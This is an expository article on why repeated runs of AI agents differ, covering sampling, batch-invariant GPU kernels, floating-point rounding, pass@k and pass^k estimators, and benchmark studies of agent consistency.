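# Reproducibility and Variance in Long AI Agent Runs

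## What would it mean to reproduce a long agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. People use agents to repair software, analyse data, answer customers and search the web, and one task can take minutes or many hours. An agent given the same task twice will usually take different steps each time. Often both attempts reach the same outcome, but sometimes one succeeds and the other fails. Anyone who wants to compare two agents, trace a failure or judge whether an agent is safe to deploy must therefore decide what they can conclude from a single attempt and what would count as reproducing its result.

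### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a request such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold, a program around the model that OpenAI calls the "harness", first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the current permissions, the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which may then request an edit to the file. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it ends the loop by writing a message to the user instead.

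In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a difference at step 3, such as a slightly different search term, stays in the model's input at every later step. The exception is when the history grows too long for the model to process at once. Codex then replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction, and two runs can differ in what that version includes.

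A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish or cut-off. The environment is everything the agent acts on: files, containers, websites, simulated users and the clock. The trajectory is the full record of the run, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define as a single chain of text. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\tau = (P,\; G_1, R_1,\; G_2, R_2,\; \ldots,\; G_K, R_K)$$

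Here $P$ is the initial prompt, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ is what the environment returns, and $K$ is the number of steps in the run. The record should include the environment's replies because they influence the model's next step, as its own output does. The formula assumes that the scaffold never shortens the history. Both scaffolds in the study kept the full history, but Codex shortens it on long tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues also define the agent as the model and scaffold together, so the same model in a new scaffold is a different agent.

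Temperature and seed control the randomness in the model's half of the loop. At each position, the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most likely token. The seed is a number that fixes a random generator's draws, so the sampler picks the same tokens given the same seed and the same scores.

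In theory, then, either temperature 0 or a fixed seed should make the model produce the same output each time, but commercial services do not promise this. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a best effort, saying outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the other parameters and an identifier for the server configuration all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* shows three short stories from requests with seed 42. Two of them share the sentence in which a point of light appears, then diverge immediately after it.

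Providers are also removing these controls. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Anthropic also tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave the setting out. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed parameter and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

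### Four senses of "the same"

Reproducing a long agent run could mean producing the same tokens from beginning to end. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019) call this kind of requirement technical replicability, which means getting precisely the same results under technically identical conditions. For an agent, those conditions include every reply from every tool, down to the timestamps in a directory listing, so few long runs could meet this standard.

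Agents can behave much alike across runs without producing identical tokens. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 short tool-calling tasks, ten times each, and scored how well the repetitions matched. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87, while the arguments passed to those tools scored 0.69. For example, an agent may search the calendar and then book a meeting in every run, but book it for different times. A log that lists only tool names will therefore make runs look more alike than they are.

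A looser standard requires only the same outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents this way. A language model plays the customer, and the conversation can take any course. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct state and whether the agent's replies contained the required facts. The paper acknowledges that an agent can break the shop's policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm and still get full marks, so two runs can reach the same outcome even if only one followed the rules.

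In the third sense, reproducing a run means getting the same distribution of outcomes over many runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat a run as one draw from a distribution over trajectories that the task, the agent and the environment jointly determine. Each task then has a success probability, which is fixed but not known exactly. Rerunning the task can change the outcome but not this probability. Two runs can therefore disagree without reproduction having failed. If the success probability is one half, for example, half of all pairs will disagree. A reproduction should instead match the success rate over a whole batch of runs, within the error expected for a batch of that size.

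Finally, a repetition may only need to support the same scientific conclusion. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) defines reproducibility as independent investigators following the original documentation and drawing the same conclusions, even if their raw outcomes or analyses differ. When the same investigators get the same result again, the paper calls it repeatability. By that standard, most agent reruns test repeatability, even if their authors use another term. The paper also warns that repeating an experiment makes its result more certain, but only new and different experiments add evidence for the underlying hypothesis.

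When the agent is the researcher, its run produces a conclusion, and runs that take different paths may or may not reach the same one. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent drew up a research plan 30 times from the same input document, consulting varying sets of papers. Separately, 35 analyses of one experiment, all starting from one fixed plan, agreed well on the physical parameters. Because the plan was fixed, this agreement does not show that 30 different plans would have led to the same physics.

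Results were less consistent in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), where agents had to reach a yes-or-no verdict from statistical data. For Opus, Sol and Terra, all three runs on identical data agreed in 70 to 85% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, they agreed in 45% of samples with no real effect and 15% of samples with a weak one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compares repeated runs like these to "many-analysts" projects, in which separate human teams study one dataset and compare findings. A single analysis by a language model may not be enough to determine whether a difference is statistically significant.

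### Who needs which

An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file at step 212 would like to reproduce the same tokens up to at least step 211, then change one thing and see what follows. With a saved trajectory, the engineer can read what happened and feed the recorded history back to the model, but the model will sample a new continuation, which may differ from the original. Consistent trajectories also matter to auditors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of trajectories separately from that of outcomes and costs, partly because varying sequences of actions complicate compliance checks. They concede that varied paths may be welcome in open-ended creative work.

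A customer who asks for a refund cares much more about the outcome than the wording. Someone who runs a benchmark needs the distribution of results across runs, because a score is supposed to describe the agent rather than one lucky or unlucky run. A reader who learns that agent A beats agent B needs that conclusion to hold in a second experiment, even if both scores change.

Safety assessment also needs the distribution, but mainly its tail. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%. The assessor also has to look at what the agent did during the run, because final outcomes are not sufficient evidence, as the unconfirmed return shows.

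### Where variation enters

Differences between runs come from five places.

- Sampling: at any temperature above 0, the sampler draws each token at random.
- Model serving: rounding in floating-point arithmetic, which can depend on the other requests that a server processes at the same moment, shifts the scores slightly even at temperature 0.
- Environment: websites change, commands time out, and a simulated user who is a language model will phrase the same complaint differently each time.
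- Grader: a language model that marks the work can give two verdicts on one trajectory.
- Model version: a provider can change the system behind a name between one run and the next.

τ-bench shows how a designer can close some of these entrances. Its database responds deterministically and a fixed program does the grading, so Yao and colleagues attribute the variation to the sampling of the agent's and the customer's messages. An agent on the open web has all five.

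### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three numbers summarise repeated runs that end in success or failure. pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers adopted pass@k for testing code generators because unit tests can pick out a working program from many candidates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of problems solved rose from 28.8% with one sample per problem to 70.2% with a hundred. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer gets one attempt and expects it to succeed.

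To estimate all three, run each task $m$ times and count its successes, $c$. For that one task the estimates are

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{m}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$ counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. Take one task with 5 successes in 10 runs, and $k=2$. The ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 10 contain only successes and 10 only failures. So pass^2 is 10/45, or 22%, and pass@2 is 35/45, or 78%.

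Putting the observed rate $\hat p$ straight into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ instead of counting gives a biased estimate of pass@k, as Chen and colleagues warn, and using $\hat p^k$ for pass^k has the same problem. The observed rate scatters around the true rate $p$, so the average of $\hat p^2$ over $m$ runs is $p^2 + p(1-p)/m$, which is more than $p^2$. With a true rate of 50% and ten runs, this shortcut gives an average of 27.5% for pass^2 instead of the true 25%, and 72.5% for pass@2 instead of 75%. The counting formulas are right on average, but they need at least $k$ runs of every task. Chen and colleagues could draw 200 samples per problem because each was a short function, but that many runs would be very expensive if each lasted hours.

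The formulas also assume that attempts are independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states explicitly. Agents can break this assumption in ways that a code generator cannot, such as by leaving files in a shared container or writing notes that the next run reads. Ten such runs provide less information than ten independent ones.

Two imaginary agents with the same pass@1 show why it helps to report more than that score. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. The last row of the table gives the outcome consistency used by Rabanser and colleagues, which is the average of $(2\hat p_i-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$. The values are what a very large number of runs would give.

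| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Agent B's pass^8 is $0.5^8$, about 1 in 256. B is by far the better agent for a user who can check results and try again. A user who has to rely on the first answer would prefer A, once they know which tasks A can do. Real agents fall between these two. The 2024 version of GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had the same 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest.

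For the same reason, you can't compute pass^k from a benchmark average. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate per trial passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. The 42% figure holds for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. Across a benchmark with an average of 75%, pass^3 can be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

A high pass@k is also useful only if something can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the unit tests. When an agent works on live systems, its failed attempts also have effects. If the third run deletes a database, a successful eighth run does not restore it.

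## Why does a model answer the same request differently, even at temperature 0?

At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token, so if two answers to the same request differ, the model's scores must have differed too. The scores differed despite identical weights and prompts because rounding depends on what else the server was processing at the time.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

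Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total for these three numbers, but other numbers can still give different totals.

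A language model's scores come from very long sums. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which repeatedly multiplies two lists of thousands of numbers and adds up the products. On a GPU, a small program called a kernel divides this work among the chip's cores. For efficiency, servers process several requests together in a batch. A large batch contains enough work for every core to compute whole sums. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum, has several cores add up one part each, and then combines the parts. For example, a sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab essay by Horace He, identifies this switch between whole and split sums as the main reason that nearly all hosted models give varying answers. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the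 server, so the same request can get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times.

The order of addition can also depend on how the server splits a single request. An example from He concerns attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has already processed and stored 80 tokens of a 128-token text. If the kernel handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 stored tokens and two for the 48 new ones. Processing all 128 together takes four blocks, which changes the order of the sum. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so its results may depend on whether the server still has the earlier part stored.

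This usually doesn't change the output, because one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one hardware configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it would choose "know" on the first configuration and "have" on the second, even though "have" leads by only 0.01 percentage points.

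A fixed seed does not solve this problem at higher temperatures. Suppose the sampler picks "know" whenever its random number is below that token's probability, and the seed produces 0.48. The sampler will then pick "know" in the first configuration and "have" in the second.

From that token on, the two runs are continuing different texts, so their answers can diverge further without any more rounding differences. If the changed token is part of an agent's search term or command, the environment will also return something different.

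### The case against concurrency

Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that concurrency causes these differences. According to that explanation, a GPU's many threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. The lab quotes a passage by Yuan and colleagues, who describe the mechanism this way, as an example.

He's first piece of evidence is a short test in which multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, even though the GPU was running many threads in parallel. Some GPU programs add numbers in order of arrival, using an operation called an atomic add. But the computation that produces a model's next token typically contains no atomic adds, because programmers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of speed. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would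 therefore return the same answers twice. An individual user gets varying answers because other people's requests to the same server change.

In a second test, multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix gives one result when the row is alone and another when it is the first of 2,048 rows, although mathematically the other rows are irrelevant. The kernel lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. *CoRun* (2026) defines the property to cover the request's position in the batch as well as the batch's size and contents. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also attributes a model's nondeterminism on a single GPU to batch size.

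The fix depends on which explanation is right. If thread timing were the cause, an identical batch could give different results on the same machine, and engineers would have to control the timing or remove the operations that depend on it. If batch size is the cause, they only need kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

He tested the second repair, batch-invariant kernels, on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Without these kernels, the model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to where the model names Feynman's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore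 have diverged later, at other near ties. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That is strong evidence for this model and this server. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment inside a commercial provider's system, where requests may also run on different kinds of hardware. Yuan and colleagues mention thread scheduling, but their results are compatible with He's account because their experiments deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. They did not test whether thread timing matters when everything else stays fixed.

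### How much it changes the results

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in twelve configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 is a larger set of such problems.

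| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure, a variation of "up to 9%", is in the top left cell of the table. On a test of 30 problems, 9 points is fewer than three problems, and the same model varied by only about 1 point on MATH500. The length of its answers varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem across configurations on AIME'24.

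Reasoning models were less stable on both tests, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most likely next tokens were often almost tied. But the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so longer outputs may explain some of the gap. Token probabilities also varied more with four GPUs than with two, somewhat more on one GPU type than the other, and more with small batches than with large ones.

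FP32 helps because its rounding errors are too small to flip most near ties. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, over 90% of problems produced diverging texts in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

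At temperatures above 0, people usually average over many samples, which reduces the effect of rounding. Yuan and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 0.7 in six configurations. With 16 samples per problem, the average AIME'24 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across configurations in BF16. With 64 samples it fell to 0.4, below the FP32 figure of 0.7. They attribute BF16's lower figure to the small size of the test. They recommend taking many samples and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single run at temperature 0.

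Commercial services vary as well. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs or the same accuracy. The gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%, where the best presumably counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst only if all ten did.

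Atıl and colleagues couldn't look inside the services, but they suspect that providers pack several customers' jobs into one input buffer, which would fit He's explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), they say insiders told them that mixing data this way may be essential for using the hardware efficiently.

Different text can still get the same score. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 requirements three times. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, but the success rate was close to 96% each time, and the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of the requirements. Agents have more opportunities to diverge. In *EnvPilot* (2026), an agent that sets up software environments succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks in three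 trials at temperature 0, though network delays may have contributed to the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues also saw coding agents vary at temperature 0.

### Deterministic serving and its price

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can now remove most of this variation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang both support batch-invariant computation, in which the kernels keep one order of addition even when another would be faster. For attention over 1,000 stored tokens, for example, He's method always uses three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 one time and a different number of pieces the next.

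Deterministic inference is slower. In He's test on a single GPU with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version, which an improved attention kernel reduced to 42 seconds. In later tests of two larger models, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* points out that a single customer can slow down others' requests, because when one request in a batch requires determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels and total throughput falls by 56%.

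Engineers have since found methods that slow the server less. In *CoRun*, the server pads every batch to a fixed size. It can then use many fast kernels unchanged, because their output depends on the size of a batch but not on its contents or a request's position in it. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and adds 5.4 to 6.9% to latency, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubles it. Xin and colleagues let the server keep its fast kernels but hold constant the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel it uses. Their system takes 4 to 17% longer per token than the standard settings.

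Part of the demand for these methods comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's attempts and another updates the weights. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from attempts that a slightly different model produced. In He's experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for the mismatch, but ran smoothly with a statistical correction or when the two programs matched bit for bit.

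He notes that even with batch invariance, a different GPU or software version may return different values. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that produces bit-identical results on different types of GPU by limiting all arithmetic to one standardised operation. Without such a system, a team that wants to replay a run next year must keep the same type of GPU and the same software.

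### What the providers promise

Customers of a commercial service can't choose its kernels, so they depend on the controls the provider offers. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed parameter and a "system fingerprint", which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind a response. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for its older interface, marks both as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

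Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses still commonly vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint are the same. He's account offers a likely reason, since the fingerprint identifies the server's configuration but not the other requests in the batch. The fingerprint mainly revealed when the system behind the model's name had changed, and its removal will make such changes harder to notice.

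Google still offers a seed. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes a "best effort" to repeat its response when the seed is fixed, and responses at temperature 0 are "mostly deterministic".

Anthropic's *Create a Message* lists no seed or temperature parameter, and its sample response includes the model's name but no identifier for the server configuration. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) indicate that some older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, still accept a temperature. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting. After an upgrade, a script that sets the temperature to 0 may therefore run at the default temperature without an error.

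OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic do not promise identical outputs in these documents. For now, exact repetition requires an open-weight model and control over the server.

### What an exact replay can't show

If the engineer whose agent deleted a file at step 212 has that control, a fixed seed, and a recording of every tool's reply, the agent will delete the file again in every replay. But if the engineer changes one sentence of the instructions and the agent issues a new command, the recording will have no reply to it, and the engineer will need a working copy of the environment from that point on.

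Even then, one changed replay is weak evidence that the new sentence fixed the problem. Any change to the prompt slightly shifts all the later scores, so it can change the outcome of a near tie regardless of what the new sentence means. To find out whether the new wording makes deletion less likely, the engineer has to run both versions many times with different seeds.

In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant kernels made the model choose the same description of Feynman's birthplace every time, without raising the probability the model assigned to it. Someone who tested only this deterministic server would have seen one text 1,000 times and would not have known that ordinary serving produced 80 different texts. For an agent, some of those other continuations might have ended in failure, and a new date in the prompt could be enough to produce one.

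A thousand replays of one trajectory therefore still count as one sample. A tester can learn more with the same technology by raising the temperature above 0 and running the agent with 100 different seeds. The tester can then count successes and failures across 100 separate trajectories and, if one of them ends with a deleted file, replay exactly that one.

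## How much do repeated runs of the same agent differ?

When researchers run one agent through the same benchmark several times, its scores usually stay within a few percentage points of each other. Results on individual tasks vary much more. For a typical coding agent, if the same task is run twice, one run succeeds and the other fails about one time in five. The overall score changes little because lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel out across tasks.

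### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the spread between repeated runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. They ran each combination at temperature 0 and at a recommended temperature, which was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2. Ten runs of all 500 tasks in each of these 12 configurations gave 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

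The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
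| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Someone who ran it only once could have reported either figure, so an apparent improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may be luck. The gap between best and worst also widens with more runs (ten runs typically span about three standard deviations, and a hundred runs about five), so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies.

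Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and the spread was larger in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, since a measured 1.5 is compatible with a true value between about 1.0 and 2.7. The data therefore don't show that temperature 0 makes agents less stable, but they don't suggest that it helps either. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

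The choice of scaffold can affect results far more than chance does. Devstral-2 solved nearly 64% of tasks with nano-agent and about 35% with R2E-Gym, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two trajectories of the same task first differ. In nano-agent, the median position for DeepSWE-preview was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens, and runs typically separated within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

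An early split between two runs is weak evidence that their outcomes will differ. Almost every pair splits early, but most pairs still end the same way because many differences in wording have no consequences.

Sometimes a small difference does seem to affect the outcome. One task was to let programs loop directly over the pages produced by Paginator, a class in the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed which file held the class and looked only there. The guess was right, but the run failed because it inserted the new method in a place that broke the Python syntax. The second run searched the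 whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grows into a different strategy. That is plausible, but one pair of runs cannot show that the phrase decided the outcome. The mistake that made the run fail came later, and another attempt from the same "search" opening might have avoided it. The researchers also expect longer runs to vary more, but they did not test this by varying task length.

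### What a stable average hides

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and averaging shrinks random variation. Suppose the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the outcomes of different tasks are independent. The variance of one run's score $r$ over $N$ tasks is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The quantity $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the within-task variance, the spread of outcomes over repeated runs of one task. It is 0 if the agent always solves the task or always fails it, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent succeeds half the time.

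The median standard deviation in the coding study was 1.5 points. Over 500 tasks, this implies an average within-task variance of $500 \times 0.015^2$, or about 0.11. A task has that variance if the agent solves it 13% or 87% of the time. A real benchmark mixes tasks the agent always or never solves with tasks it solves about half the time.

Two runs of task $i$ disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so an average variance of 0.11 means that two runs of the whole benchmark disagree on about 110 of the 500 tasks. Each run is equally likely to be the successful one on any of those tasks, so the differences mostly cancel, and the two totals typically differ by only about 10 tasks, or 2 points.

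An agent that had a one-half chance of solving each of the 500 tasks would be as inconsistent as possible, yet its score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points is two-thirds of that maximum, even though it looks small on a leaderboard.

This calculation would overstate how unstable individual tasks are if something such as a slow server affected many tasks in the same run. But results from repeated attempts also differ a lot. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so it had mixed results on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had mixed results on 27%.

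In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, five times on each of 32 test cases. Their benchmark pairs each of 16 Java programming scenarios with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude. The model passed the automated checks every time in 15 cases and never in one. The other 16 had at least one pass and one failure, so all the variation in passing came from half of the cases. The results imply an average within-task variance of about 0.13, close to the figure for the coding agents above.

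The overall AgentLens score, a "quality index" from 0 to 100, still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, and the paper describes the benchmark as stable. The index is the average of six components, one from the automated checks and five from ratings by language models. By the formula above, the pass rate on the checks alone should have a standard deviation of about 6 points over 32 cases, but averaging divides its contribution to the index by six. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in the index to the checks.

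The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to expose the variance, so a stronger agent might switch between passing and failing on fewer cases. But five runs can miss unstable cases. An agent with a 90% chance of success passes five times in a row 59% of the time, so some of the 15 cases that always passed may fail in a sixth run.

### Same average, different consistency

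Two agents with nearly the same average score can differ greatly in how often their outcomes change between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a booking, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to an application. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user, and a program checks the database records at the end. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on each task.

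The table shows four of the models. The last column gives an estimate of how often two runs of the same task end differently, averaged over all tasks. This estimate is calculated from the published standard errors, which reflect how much success rates differ between tasks.

| Model | Average success | Tasks never solved | Solved in some runs | Solved in all 20 | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
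| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | about 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | about 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | about 7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | about 26% |

The averages of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate statistically, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was almost twice as high for Opus. GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points below GPT-5.4, yet it also solved far more tasks on every attempt than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-6 Astra when each gets 20 attempts and there is a way to recognise a successful one, since it solved 91% of tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 71%. Of the two imaginary agents with the same pass@1, GPT-5.4 is more like the one that had an even chance on each task, while Opus and GPT-6 Astra are more like the one that always solved the same tasks.

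GPT-5.4 solved 25% of tasks in all 20 runs, which is an unbiased estimate of its pass^20. Li and colleagues report 30.6% because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. They prefer this biased estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with even one failure, so it barely distinguishes between models on difficult tasks.

Failed runs are often hard to identify from the agent's behaviour. Across 12 models, 81% of failed runs ended normally after the agent had made at least one call to change the records. An employee who reads only the closing message could easily mistake such a run for a success.

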